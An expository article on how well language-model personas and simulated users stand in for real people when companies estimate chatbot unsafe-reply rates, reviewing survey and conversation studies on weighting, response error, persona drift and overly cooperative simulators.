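Personas can behave realistically and still give the wrong rate for their cell. Suppose that distressed young users, real or simulated, get an unsafe reply 10% of the time if their distress is acute and 2% if it is mild. The company made three-quarters of the personas in cell B acute, which gives its 8% rate. If only a quarter of the real people in that cell are acutely distressed, their rate is 4%. The four-point gap is composition error within the cell, although the formulas above classify it as response error. Splitting the cell by severity would remove it.

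So the company should weight on the attributes that affect how real users fare. Even a few hundred real conversations are a better guide to those attributes than the persona test, because simulated users may respond to different attributes than people do. In the European study, country accounted for 32% of the predictable variation in people's answers but 9% in GPT-5-mini's, while personal values accounted for 37% in people's and 70% in GPT-5-mini's. A tester who chose cells from GPT-5-mini's answers would have kept personal values and might have dropped country, the strongest single predictor of people's answers on several questions.

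A badly chosen set of cells can also make personas look accurate. Tigre and Souto recommend checking the calibration slope, which shows how far real answers rise, on average, for each one-point rise in the matching simulated answers. The ideal slope is 1, and they accept anything from 0.5 to 1.5. When they grouped the respondents in the 2016 survey by age, every slope was between 0.61 and 0.98. Among people of the same party, the slopes were between about zero and 0.27. This is probably because each age group contains both Democrats and Republicans, and a model can easily simulate each side preferring its own party. Among Democrats alone, the simulated ratings were almost no use for predicting who felt warmer toward the party, and they were nearly 19 points too low on average.

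Tigre and Souto conclude that the check should use the groups whose errors are most likely to differ. For a chatbot, that would mean prioritizing distress and the reason for the conversation over age and sex. The slope also can't detect a uniform bias, because adding 20 points to every simulated answer would leave it unchanged. A company using the slope should also compare the average in each cell, because the population rate is calculated from these averages.

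### Missing groups and uneven judging

Weighting also requires overlap, which means the panel must include some personas from every group in the target population. Tigre and Souto test this by training a classifier to tell persona profiles from real customers' profiles and turning its output into weights. They regard overlap as adequate if the effective sample size is more than 10% of the panel, and they advise giving up if it is below 1%. The company's panel keeps 48%, well above the 10% threshold. They also advise giving up if the classifier separates the two sets almost perfectly, scoring above 0.95 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

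A panel could pass both tests with an entire group missing. If teenagers were 10% of a chatbot's users, and the panel had none but matched everyone else exactly, all the personas would get equal weights and the effective sample size would be 100% of the panel. The classifier could distinguish only the teenagers from the personas, so it would score about 0.55. The company would do better to list the groups among its users and count the personas in each.

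Weighting also changes how much the judge model's mistakes matter. If the judge misses the same share of unsafe replies in every cell and never flags a safe one, all the measured rates shrink by the same factor. The estimated population rate is then too low, but the ratio between two chatbots' rates is still right, provided the judge treats both chatbots alike. Judges are unlikely to be that consistent, since a reply to someone in crisis is harder to score than a reply about a recipe.

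Suppose the judge misses a quarter of the unsafe conversations with distressed users and wrongly flags 0.5% of the safe conversations with everyone else. The table shows how many points each mistake would add to or subtract from the example's rates.

| Judge's mistake | Effect on raw average | Effect on weighted average |
|---|---|---|
| Misses a quarter of unsafe conversations with distressed users | −0.85 | −0.12 |
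| Flags 0.5% of safe conversations with other users | +0.25 | +0.46 |

The rare false alarms distort the weighted average more than the frequent misses do, because undistressed users are 93% of the population. Reviewers can find the false alarms quickly, since the judge flagged only five conversations in cells A and C, and a person could read them in about an hour. If one of the two flagged conversations in cell C were harmless, the weighted rate would drop by 0.285 points, a fifth of its value. To find the misses, reviewers have to read a random sample of the conversations that the judge passed in each cell.

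### Simulated users who change with the chatbot

Companies often run the same personas against two versions of a chatbot and attribute any difference in results to the chatbot. This is sound in a randomized trial with real people, because the software someone is assigned can't change who they were beforehand. But Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Illusion of Intervention* that the chatbot version can change a simulated user's pre-existing traits.

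A persona leaves out most facts about a person, and the model playing it fills them in from the whole conversation, including the chatbot's messages. Lin and colleagues give the example of a 30-year-old man who talks to two health coaches. If one coach discusses exercise in technical terms and the other keeps to generalities, the model may play him as a serious athlete with the first and as someone who rarely exercises with the second. If the simulated user is happier with the second coach, that coach may be better, or the less active man may be easier to please.

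In the company's test, the simulated users in cell B might divide evenly between acute distress, with a 12% risk of an unsafe reply, and mild distress, with a 4% risk, for an average of 8%. If a new version of the chatbot asks more clinical questions and three-quarters of the same personas then describe acute distress, the cell's rate rises to 10%, even though the risk for each kind of user is unchanged. Weighting can't correct this, because age and distress, the only attributes with population shares, haven't changed.

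To detect such drift, Lin and colleagues use a negative control, a term from epidemiology for an outcome that the treatment can't affect. After each conversation, the tester asks the simulated user about something the chatbot couldn't have changed, such as race or a long-held belief. If the answers differ between the two versions of the chatbot by more than chance would explain, the versions were talking to different people. The question has to relate to the trait that is drifting, because a stable answer about race would reveal little about a shift in the severity of depression. The company could ask whether the user had ever been hospitalized for depression. Lin and colleagues found signs of drift in simulated users played by several major families of models.

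Their remedy is to add attributes to the persona. They run both versions, ask each simulated user about a relevant attribute, pick one of the answers at random and write it into the persona for both versions. They then rerun the test and repeat this if the negative control still differs. In surveys and in multi-turn conversations, adding attributes closely related to the comparison reduced the bias substantially. Adding less relevant attributes helped inconsistently and sometimes made the bias worse.

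The same gap-filling happens when a tester edits a persona. Amidei and colleagues, for example, raised the psychoticism score and got far more non-binary people. Gap-filling can help when estimating a population rate. Real people under 30 differ from older people in income, health and other ways, so a model that fills in those differences correctly makes the cell more realistic. It causes errors if the company attributes the whole difference between the cells to age, or if the model fills in the wrong details.

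Lin and colleagues' remedy is meant to make a comparison between two versions fair. It doesn't make the personas representative, because the added attributes are the model's guesses about what such users are like. A company that also wants to estimate a population rate should take these attributes from data on real users where it can. If it adds severity of distress, it also needs to know how many of its users are acutely distressed, so that it can weight on severity too.

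## Where simulated survey respondents differ from real ones

Response error can mean that simulated respondents give the wrong answer on average, agree with one another too much, hold combinations of views that few people hold, or change their answers too easily. Surveys provide the clearest evidence on these errors because researchers can put the same questions to real people and to personas with the same profiles. The results below come from surveys and may not hold for conversations with a chatbot.

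The idea of simulating survey respondents with language models spread in 2023, when Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 detailed profiles of Americans and found that its answers came close to those of real people for some surveys and groups. In the same year, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues found in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* that telling a model to answer as a member of a particular group moved its answers only slightly toward that group's. In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (2024), Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues had ChatGPT adopt different personas. Its answers varied less than people's, showed different associations between variables, and changed with the wording of the prompt and with updates to the model.

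Newer models haven't reliably fixed these problems. Morris, Leff and Enns (2025), in *The Limits of Synthetic Samples in Survey Research*, built personas from 1,500 US adults and compared four set-ups, from GPT-4o with basic profiles to GPT-5 with each person's voting record and opinion of Trump's tariffs. A different set-up did best on each of three political questions. GPT-5 with all the extra information came within one percentage point on voting intentions for Congress, but it missed opinion on immigration by 11.3 points and was the worst of the four on Trump's approval rating. The research comes from Verasight, which sells surveys of real people and so has an interest in the outcome.

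Better information about each person seems to improve simulated answers more than a better model does. In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) built personas from earlier answers in a Dutch panel that has surveyed the same people for years, then had three recent models predict later answers. Without any information about the person, GPT-5.4 matched 48% of individual answers. With a summary of the person's history and the most relevant past answers, the three models matched between 51% and 54%. The predicted distribution of answers to each question improved much more, but still differed noticeably from the real one.

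### Overall percentages

Simulated respondents do best on questions that pollsters ask often. In Verasight's first test, they came within about four points on familiar political questions. The company later invited pollsters and market researchers to submit questions, on topics from the state of democracy to whether the respondent could beat a velociraptor in a fight. In *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?*, Morris and Leff (2026) put these questions to 2,000 US adults and had GPT-5.2 answer as each of them. Across 52 single-answer questions, the simulated share choosing each option was off by an average of 14.5 points.

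The error was 12.1 points for politics and 23.4 for health care. It was only 2.5 points on whether restricting Black Lives Matter protests is acceptable, but 30 on people's own experience of inadequate medical care. The prompt included each person's 2024 vote, which is a good predictor of views on protests but a poor one of experiences with medical care. This is discouraging for safety testers, who mostly need to simulate personal circumstances.

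Elections let researchers compare simulated respondents with actual votes instead of another survey. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* reports that synthetic polls of 14 races missed the margin between the two parties by 8.3 points, compared with 6.4 for polling averages on the same day.

Even a close match on overall percentages is weak evidence that personas work. Doudkin compared simulated panels with real surveys in nine pairings of a language model and a set of questions. When up to 500 personas picked their answers, the average error was 12.39 points. When Doudkin asked each model directly, without personas, what percentage of the population would choose each option, the average error fell to 6.27 points, and it was lower in all nine pairings. Having personas give a probability for each option instead of picking one reduced their average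 error to 5.34 points, but they beat the direct question in only four of the nine pairings. Gordon and colleagues at Prolific also found that demographic personas did worse than a single direct estimate.

A model may also remember published national results. Doudkin therefore calculated the answers of three narrow demographic groups for which no published table existed. The personas' answers were off by 7.65 points on average, even when Doudkin counted only the better answer format each time. Using the national percentages for every group gave an error of 7.00 points, so telling the model who was answering did not improve on the national figures. Doudkin discloses a commercial interest in simulated panels, which makes this unfavorable result more credible. In the running example, a company whose simulated users matched a known overall rate of unsafe replies still couldn't assume that the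 rates in cells A to D were right.

In Morris and Leff's comparison, each persona copied a real respondent and the researchers had already applied survey weights, so further weighting could do little to reduce the errors. Nearly all of the 14.5 points must be response error.

### Percentages within groups

In Verasight's first test, the totals were off by four points, but results within groups were off by an average of 10 points, and by up to 30 in the smallest groups. Part of that 30-point error is probably chance, because a survey of 1,500 people includes few members of a small group and so measures their real opinions poorly. But the larger errors within groups also show how errors in different groups can cancel out in the total.

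Reweighting can stop these errors from cancelling out. Suppose a simulated percentage is 10 points too high for adults under 50 and 10 points too low for older adults. The errors cancel in a population split evenly between the two groups. If a company reweights the panel to match a chatbot's users, 80% of whom are under 50, the estimate becomes 6 points too high even though the weights are correct.

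The errors are larger for some groups than for others. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Chapekis, Lau and colleagues, 2026) reports that simulated surveys were especially inaccurate for Republicans and Black adults. *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?* (Shor, Kennedy and Austin, 2026) compares 18 models with a large US election survey and also finds weaknesses within groups, as well as severe sensitivity to prompt wording. In the Dutch data, however, Jia and colleagues found no large differences in accuracy by gender, age or household type. These findings are compatible because the Dutch comparison did not cover race or party.

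Adding a persona can make a model's answers less accurate for some groups. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues, 2026) tested two models on 31 questions from the US part of the World Values Survey. For each real respondent, the models answered every question once without a persona and once with up to eight of the respondent's attributes, such as age, income and religion. Across more than 70,000 pairs of respondent and question, the personas did not clearly improve accuracy overall and often reduced it. Accuracy barely changed on most questions. The losses were mainly on a few questions and in groups with few members in the survey, so a tester who looked only at the average would have missed them. Both models were small, and one dates from 2023, so a leading model might do better.

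In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, Bang, Kim and Min (2026) measured how much personas exaggerate the differences between groups. They used three US surveys and gave each persona a real respondent's age, gender, race, education, party and ideology. The table shows the results for a survey of 622 people about climate, taxes and other political issues. A value of 1 would mean the personas matched real people. Two random samples of real people differed from each other by at most about 20% on any of these measures.

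| Simulated value divided by the human value | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma-4-26B | GPT-6.1-Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between Democrats and Republicans | 1.84 | 1.76 | 2.23 |
| Spread of answers within each party | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Share of variation that party explains | 3.18 | 4.30 | 7.56 |
| Correlation between answers on unrelated issues | 1.73 | 2.80 | 4.65 |

GPT-6.1-Sol, the most advanced of the three, was the least realistic on every measure. But it answered all of a persona's questions together, while the other models answered them separately, which may have made its answers more uniform.

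Weighting can reduce these errors for a group made up of several cells, but not for a group that is a single cell. If the young Democrats in a panel are more educated than real ones, for example, weighting by education will correct their average answer, as long as the personas at each level of education answer realistically.

### Spread within a group

Simulated people with the same profile disagree much less than real people do, as the over-determined answers in the European Social Survey comparison showed. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (Bafna, MacComas and colleagues, 2026) found the same among simulated residents of the Baltimore area. On 22 questions, the variance of their answers averaged 0.06 on a common scale, compared with 0.10 for real residents. For example, 85% of the simulated residents said they walked "a few times a week", compared with 16% of the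 real ones. The distributions of simulated and real answers differed significantly on 20 of the 22 questions.

In extreme cases, an answer is missing entirely from the simulated responses. Doudkin's survey questions let people select several options, and in 66 of the 128 combinations of model and option, no simulated respondent selected the option. In two of the five models' panels, no simulated American had visited an emergency room, although 22% of real respondents had. Morris and Leff also found that no simulated respondent picked one option that 40% of real people picked on a question of this type, and they excluded all such questions from their main results.

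More detailed personas don't necessarily restore the variety found among real people. *The Persona Fidelity Gap* compares about 268,000 Amazon reviewers with personas built from real reviewers' histories. On a measure of similarity where 1 means identical tastes, real people in the same group scored between 0.56 and 0.68, and the personas scored between 0.94 and 0.99. The personas still ranked products fairly accurately, so they would have looked good in a check of individual products.

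Asking for probabilities works better in surveys. When Doudkin's personas gave a percentage chance for each option, every option in the national surveys got some support. This was almost guaranteed, since a single persona giving an option a 1% chance lifts its total above zero. Chatbot tests have no obvious equivalent, because the simulated user has to write a single message each time.

Weighting can't recover an answer that no persona gives. It can change the spread of a whole panel by giving more weight to groups that differ from the rest, but personas in the same cell normally have equal weights, so the spread within each cell stays just as narrow. The exaggerated gaps between groups can also hide this narrowness, because a simulated panel might have the right total amount of disagreement but too much of it between the parties and too little within them.

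### Links between attitudes

A simulated panel could match the real percentages on every question and still give individual respondents the wrong combinations of answers. Political scientists have long found that most people's views are only loosely connected, so someone's opinion on climate policy is a poor guide to their opinion on veterans' health care. People who follow politics closely have more consistent views.

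*Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems* (Barrie and Cerina, 2026) compared 28 models with the 2024 General Social Survey, a long-running US study, on 52 attitude questions. One measure was how much of the variation in answers a single underlying dimension, such as left versus right, could explain. The simulated respondents' attitudes were substantially more tightly linked to one another than real people's were, and much of that linkage came from the demographic traits in the personas. The simulated answers also lacked secondary patterns that appear in real ones, such as those that distinguish two people at the same point on the main dimension.

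Bang and colleagues compare the simulated public to "a population of ideologues". They found that simulated respondents' answers on unrelated issues were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as real people's, depending on the model and survey.

Jia and colleagues sorted people into clusters by their answers, once using the real answers and once using the simulated ones, and checked whether the same people ended up together. In one of the two prediction tasks, 11 of the 12 combinations of model and persona type scored about 0.01 or less on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The twelfth scored 0.13. A market researcher who used these personas to identify types of customer would have found types that don't match those in the real data.

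Correlations between traits don't affect the percentage of users who have any one trait, but they matter whenever an outcome depends on a combination of traits. Suppose 20% of a chatbot's users distrust doctors, 20% want to change their medication, and unsafe replies occur only when both are true. If the correlation between the two traits is 0.1, 5.6% of users have both. If the correlation is 0.3 among the simulated personas, 8.8% of them have both, and the test overstates the risk by more than half.

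Weighting does little to reduce the excess correlation between simulated respondents' answers on unrelated issues. Bang and colleagues reweighted the personas so that their answers matched published totals. They also adjusted the answers to match published results for each party. After that adjustment, on the survey in the table, the correlation was 1.21 times the human level for Qwen without reweighting and 1.23 times with it. For Gemma, it was 2.03 times without reweighting and 2.04 times with it. A tester could weight on a specific combination of answers if someone had counted how many real users gave it, but there are far too many possible combinations to count them all.

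### Stability when asked again

Researchers commonly try to make the answers less stereotyped by raising the model's temperature (a setting that makes its choices more random), telling it that real people hold mixed views, or writing a life story for each persona. These remedies often weaken the excessive correlations, and until recently that seemed to show that they worked.

Bang and colleagues checked whether the simulated people still had stable opinions, using a survey that had asked most of its respondents the same questions twice, ten days apart. With Qwen, the personas that used these remedies reached only 33% to 59% of the human level of consistency. They switched sides on an issue in 14.9% to 18.1% of cases, compared with 8.1% for real people. Someone who surveyed such a panel twice would wrongly conclude that public opinion was shifting.

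Randomness in answers reduces correlations whether or not the personas have become more realistic. If people's answers to each of two questions correlate at only 0.5 with their own answers on another day, a correlation of 0.4 between the underlying opinions will appear as 0.2. When the researchers made the same Qwen personas answer as consistently as people, the excessive correlations came back.

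How often simulated respondents change sides depends on the model. With Gemma, nearly every type of persona changed sides less often than people did. Simulated respondents can also seem consistent only because they repeat answers from the prompt. Bafna and colleagues asked six questions that people had answered a year earlier and included those answers in the prompt. Every simulated respondent with an earlier answer repeated it exactly.

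Bang and colleagues' own remedy is to give personas lasting differences instead of random ones. Each persona gets a level of interest in politics, priorities among six values such as security and tradition, and a note of the issues on which it is more liberal or conservative than people with similar politics. Personas with little interest in politics deviate most often. The researchers then make each persona's answers more consistent and adjust the panel to match published survey results, usually broken down by party.

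When the researchers compared methods at 90% of human consistency, this one came closest to people's correlations in all six combinations of two open models and three surveys. In the survey from the table, Qwen's error fell to 1.65, compared with 2.15 for the best alternative and 1.10 between two samples of real people. Adding irrelevant facts such as hobbies gave an error of 2.10, so the improvement didn't come from longer prompts. With GPT-6.1-Sol, the method helped when they adjusted the answers to match overall results, but did worse than the plain persona when they adjusted them separately for each party.

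Weighting doesn't change how consistently a persona answers when asked the same question again. Inconsistent answers mostly add noise to an average over one round of questions, so they hardly matter there, but they matter a lot for results over time. If 10% of users provoke an unsafe reply in every conversation and the rest never do, 10% of users will have received one after ten conversations. If every user has a 10% chance in each conversation, about 65% will have received one, although the rate per conversation is the same.

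### When comparisons are right and levels are wrong

Suppose real support for a policy rises from 50% to 54% after people read an argument for it, while simulated support rises from 30% to 42%. Both simulated levels are far too low, but the direction of the change is right because most of the error is present both before and after the argument, so it cancels when one level is subtracted from the other. The simulated change is still three times too large. If a simulation tripled every effect in this way, it would still rank arguments correctly from weakest to strongest.

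Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, collected 70 preregistered survey experiments on nationally representative US samples, with 105,165 participants. They had GPT-4 answer as representative samples of Americans shown the same materials, then compared its answers between conditions. Across 476 effects, the simulated effects correlated with the real ones at 0.85, making them at least as accurate as human forecasters' predictions.

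That is a strong result for a model from 2023, and memorization doesn't seem to explain it, because the correlation remained high for experiments whose results weren't public when the model's training data ended. But Bafna and colleagues note that in the version published in *Nature* in 2026, the simulated effects were systematically too large. In a second collection of 15 very large studies, the correlations were lower, though still similar to those of expert forecasters.

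*Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (Kolluri, Wu and colleagues) reports that training models on 2.9 million individual responses from 210 experiments meaningfully improved their predictions of how people respond, including in studies the models had never seen.

Bang and colleagues also found that simulated respondents matched the pattern of real effects but exaggerated their size. In their experiment, people read a news story about crime, terrorism, health care or economic stimulus, then rated federal spending in five areas. The 20 effects simulated with Qwen correlated with the real ones at 0.85. But on average, a story moved real opinion on its own topic by 0.10 standard deviations and simulated opinion by 0.64. A likely reason is that real readers have settled opinions and don't pay full attention, while personas consist of a few attributes and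 have little besides the story to shape their answers. Giving the personas more stable opinions reduced the effect to between 0.39 and 0.48, still several times too large.

The most careful test of simulated respondents as a practical tool is Bafna and colleagues' study of the Baltimore survey. The survey's designers had more questions than space, so they could benefit from knowing in advance which ones nearly everybody would answer the same way and which would divide groups of residents. The researchers gave GPT-4.1 the profiles of 1,271 people from the 2025 survey, with their answers to 258 questions, and had it answer 22 questions that were new in 2026. They registered the predictions in July 2026, before anyone had answered the new questions, so the model couldn't have memorized the results.

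When 1,161 residents later took the survey, the simulation's ranking of the 22 questions by average answer matched theirs fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.71. Two statistical predictions from the 2025 data reached only about 0.2. The simulation was even better at predicting how city and county residents would differ, with a rank correlation of 0.88, as high as the agreement between two random halves of the real sample. The correlation was 0.68 for differences between Black and white residents and 0.57 for differences between people with full-time jobs and unemployed people. The last result met the registered standard only after the researchers corrected a coding error.

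The simulation failed to predict differences between conservatives and liberals, with a rank correlation of 0.08. Those differences were small and hard to measure in Baltimore, where the two halves of the real sample agreed at only 0.35. The simulation also didn't reliably predict which questions would produce the most varied answers. It was much better at predicting which group would give the higher answer than how large the gap would be. Knowing which group would be higher may be enough for questionnaire design, since the survey itself will measure the gap.

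Doudkin's data suggest why rankings hold up. Across 30 demographic groups, the simulated probabilities tracked which groups were above or below average on a given option, with typical correlations of 0.79 for one model and 0.86 for another. Doudkin chose groups that differed widely, which probably raised these correlations. But the simulated percentages were off by about 4.5 points per option on average, in the same direction across groups. A shared error cancels out when two groups are compared, but an estimated rate includes all of it.

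Weighting can improve a comparison if the effect differs between groups and the panel has the wrong mix of those groups. Suppose a new version of a chatbot reduces unsafe replies by 3 percentage points for distressed users and 1 point for everyone else, but both reductions are twice as large with simulated users. In a simulated panel that is half distressed, the average reduction is 4 points. Weighted to a population with 7% distressed users, it is 2.28 points. The true figure is 1.14 points, so weighting removes most of the error, but the estimate is still twice the true value. A company relying on this estimate would correctly prefer the new version but overestimate how many unsafe replies it would prevent.

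## Where simulated chatbot users differ from real ones

Unlike a survey respondent, who only has to pick an answer, a chatbot user also decides what to mention and when, whether to object to a bad reply, and when to give up. Any of these decisions can affect whether the chatbot says something unsafe. Researchers have begun to compare people and simulated users in conversation, sometimes by giving both the same tasks. Most of this work doesn't measure unsafe replies, so safety testers have to infer whether their own rates of unsafe replies would be too high or too low.

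### The same tasks for people and simulators

Two studies use τ-bench, a test of customer-service chatbots. The user has a task, such as returning an order or changing a flight, and a program then checks whether the chatbot made the right changes in the company's database.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 US adults play the customer in 165 of these tasks, with three people per task, and then ran 31 simulators on the same tasks with the same chatbot. The simulated customers were too polite and too helpful. GPT-4o used a polite expression in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people. Only 1% of its messages were three words or shorter, compared with 29% of people's. Simulators also tended to give every relevant detail at the start and seldom complained when something went wrong. One person returning an air purifier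 took eight turns, sending fragments such as a name and ZIP code when asked, while GPT-4o finished the same task in three turns.

The chatbot completed 63.6% of the tasks with people. With most general-purpose simulators it completed more, up to 77.8%. A company relying on the simulator with the highest rate would have estimated a failure rate of 22.2% instead of 36.4%, underestimating failures by about two-fifths. Four models trained to imitate people gave success rates below 63.6%, but the researchers attribute this to trouble following instructions.

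If unsafe replies work the same way, tests with cooperative simulated users underestimate the rate of unsafe replies. A user who accepts the first refusal never tests whether the chatbot gives in to the fifth request. A user who mentions an illness and debts in the first message gives the chatbot a warning that many real users would leave out. Kempermann and colleagues found that advice to highly vulnerable people became somewhat safer when the question included such facts. The direction of the error is harder to predict for a chatbot that goes along with delusions, because an agreeable simulated user might encourage it to continue, while a real user might lose interest and leave.

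In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that simulated customers succeeded less often than real people on some tasks and more often on others. They ran each of τ-bench's retail tasks five times, with GPT-4o as both chatbot and customer, and picked three tasks for each possible number of successes, from zero to five. People in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria then tried these 18 tasks with the same chatbot. US participants succeeded 30.8% of the time on the tasks where the simulated customer had never succeeded, and 39.0% of the time on those where it had succeeded in three of the five runs (60%).

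Part of the error on the hardest tasks may come from selecting them on so few runs. A task with a true success rate of 20% fails five times in a row about a third of the time, so some of these tasks were probably easier than they looked. This selection effect explains less of the error on the moderately difficult tasks.

Across all six levels, the simulated customers succeeded 50% of the time by design and the US participants 45.2%, so the errors mostly canceled. They wouldn't cancel in a test with a different mix of tasks. Safety testers often write hard cases, and simulated users could overstate the unsafe-reply rate on those while understating it in ordinary conversations. The estimated population rate would then be too high or too low depending on how common the hard cases are among real users.

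The same simulated average of 50% nearly matched the 50.6% success rate of Standard American English speakers but was much higher than the 39.4% rate of African American Vernacular English speakers. Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% for Standard American English speakers and 33.4% for African American Vernacular English speakers, though the second figure comes from only 22 people. Differences between countries were not statistically significant. The simulated customers had no demographic profiles, so reweighting them by dialect would have changed nothing. If a chatbot also misunderstands some groups more often when they describe symptoms or distress, tests with generic simulated users will underestimate how often it gives those groups unsafe replies.

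The people in both studies were also playing a role. Someone given a stranger's shopping problem may misread the instructions, while a real customer already knows what the problem is. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated customers. They attributed 62% of the failures with people to the user alone, compared with 40% of those with simulated customers. Some of the gap between people and simulators may therefore reflect confusion that real customers wouldn't have.

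Simulated conversations are not consistently longer or shorter than real ones. Length matters because each extra reply is another chance for an unsafe one. If each reply had an independent 1% risk of being unsafe, 7.7% of eight-turn conversations would contain an unsafe reply, compared with 3.0% of three-turn conversations. The air-purifier conversation suggests that simulated users finish too soon, but Seshadri and colleagues found similar numbers of turns for people and simulators. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), the standard simulated users wrote more messages than the real ones. A company can easily compare the length of its simulated conversations with its own records of real ones.

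Telling the simulator to behave more like a person has had mixed results. Zhou, Sun and colleagues instructed GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, push back and show frustration. The share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human rate of 11% on those tasks. But expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, about twice the human rate, and the average gap between simulated and human success rates grew from 18 to 29 percentage points. Seshadri and colleagues report that limiting politeness narrowed the gap for the groups their simulator had represented worst.

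### Measuring the distance from real users

Comparing a few features, such as politeness, can miss other differences. In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) tried to compare behavior as a whole. They took 5,000 real chatbot conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing, used a language model to extract what each user wanted, and gave those goals to 24 simulators. Another model described how each user had behaved, for example how they made requests and gave feedback. Software then sorted the descriptions into 500 groups of similar behavior.

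The researchers compared how real and simulated conversations were distributed across these groups using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they differ more. Two sets of real conversations with similar goals differed by 0.028 for coding and 0.020 for writing. Conversations from the best general-purpose simulator, Gemini 3.1 Pro, differed from real ones by 0.246 for coding and 0.466 for writing. In coding conversations, it seldom produced the terse, businesslike messages that real users send, and it added greetings and thanks that they leave out.

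To reduce the gap, they mixed simulators, choosing one at random for each conversation. Pairing Gemini 3.1 Pro with GPT-5.4 reduced the divergence to 0.226 for coding and 0.459 for writing. With the difference between two sets of real users subtracted, the gap shrank by about 9% for coding and less than 2% for writing. Mixing works when one simulator shows behavior that the other lacks, but many of the 24 simulators behaved similarly. Like reweighting personas, mixing can't add behavior that no simulator produces.

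Retraining the simulator seems to achieve more than changing its prompt. *AUTOSIM* (Zerhoudi, Mitrovic and Granitzer, 2026) studied simulated users of a conversational search engine. A prompted model wrote 37.5 words per message, compared with 12.8 for real users. A classifier could tell its messages from real ones with a score of 0.88, where 0.5 is guessing, and no prompt the researchers tried brought the score below 0.85. After they trained a small model on real users' messages and repeatedly rewarded it for fooling a classifier, the score fell to 0.45, no better than guessing.

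That training also changed the search engine's measured quality. On turns where real users' searches found nothing relevant, the prompted simulator found something relevant 57% of the time, because it wrote fuller requests. Where real users' searches did poorly, it overestimated search quality by 0.136 on a scale from 0 to 1, and prompting it to write short messages only reduced the error to 0.087. The retrained simulator's error was 0.014, small enough to be due to chance. Using the prompted simulator hid failures where real users got the worst results, and in a safety test this would make the measured rate of unsafe replies too low.

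*DIAL* (2025) applies similar training to conversations about mental-health support and reports that the resulting simulators reliably predict how well real models perform. However, a trained simulator may not work outside the kind of conversation it learned from. In the coding conversations, the trained simulator HumanLM-opinion came about as close to real users as Gemini 3.1 Pro did. On the τ-bench tasks, it scored 46.9 out of 100 for overall resemblance to people, compared with 76.0 for the best simulator.

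The measured distance between simulated and real users doesn't show whether an unsafe-reply rate is too high or too low. A simulator could be far from real users only because its users say thank you too often, which may not affect safety. Another could be much closer overall but lack the one kind of user who gets dangerous advice.

### Users who are too careful

Many harms require the user to do something unwise, such as typing a password into a chat. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Behaviors?*, tested whether simulated people make such choices the way real people do. They turned 15 published studies of people into 30 tests and ran them with 12 models. In 11 of the tests, the simulated participant chose an action, such as whether to reveal something sensitive, in a single decision rather than over a conversation.

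The simulated people often followed security advice too rigidly. In one test, real participants disclosed more when a website showed a link to its privacy policy. When the personas described a general attitude to security, at least 99 of 100 simulated participants gave false information with or without the link. When the personas were written for that specific situation, all 100 gave false information without the link, but only 21 did with it.

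Another test concerned the control paradox. Real people had revealed more sensitive information when given explicit control over which of their answers would be published, even though they could have used that control to protect themselves. With some combinations of model and persona, simulated people given the same control revealed less. A company testing a new privacy setting on these simulated people could conclude that it makes users more cautious when it makes them less cautious.

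The models' average scores across all 30 tests ranged from 50 to 64 out of 100, and larger models often did worse than smaller ones. The average for the 11 action tests was about 56, only slightly above the 50 that the researchers' formula gives a simulation in which the experiment had no effect. The formula also gives more points for a larger simulated effect in the right direction, even if it is larger than the effect on real people.

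Cautious personas will probably make the unsafe-reply rate too low for harms that depend on a careless step by the user. For example, if the user never pastes in a medical record, the chatbot can't mishandle it. For bad advice about security itself, the rate could be too low or too high, because a cautious user may ask more questions and so give the chatbot more chances to get something wrong.

### Simulated psychiatric patients

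*The Average Patient* (2026) studies the simulated users most similar to those in a test like SIM-VAIL. It compares questionnaire answers from 17 models playing people with psychiatric symptoms with real people's answers from nine reference samples. One questionnaire, the PHQ-9, rates nine symptoms of depression from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"). The researchers compared simulated and real people with the same total score, so any remaining differences were in which symptoms they had.

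Real people with fairly high questionnaire totals often lacked some symptoms. Someone might sleep badly and feel exhausted but have no trouble concentrating. Between 47% and 62% of these people reported all of the first eight symptoms, depending on the totals compared, while at least 99% of simulated patients did with every model. Across the questionnaires, simulated patients with the same total varied 1.5 to 11 times less than real people.

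The models were less realistic than people faking symptoms. In one of the source studies, researchers asked uninjured students to feign post-traumatic symptoms for money. These students answered "not at all" 0.90 times as often as injured students with the same total scores. Models playing injured students did so at most 0.37 times as often.

The simulated patients also reported more severe depression than they were assigned. Models told that they were mildly depressed gave a median PHQ-9 total of 12, although the mild range ends at 9. Models told that they were moderately depressed gave a median of 17, although the moderate range ends at 14.

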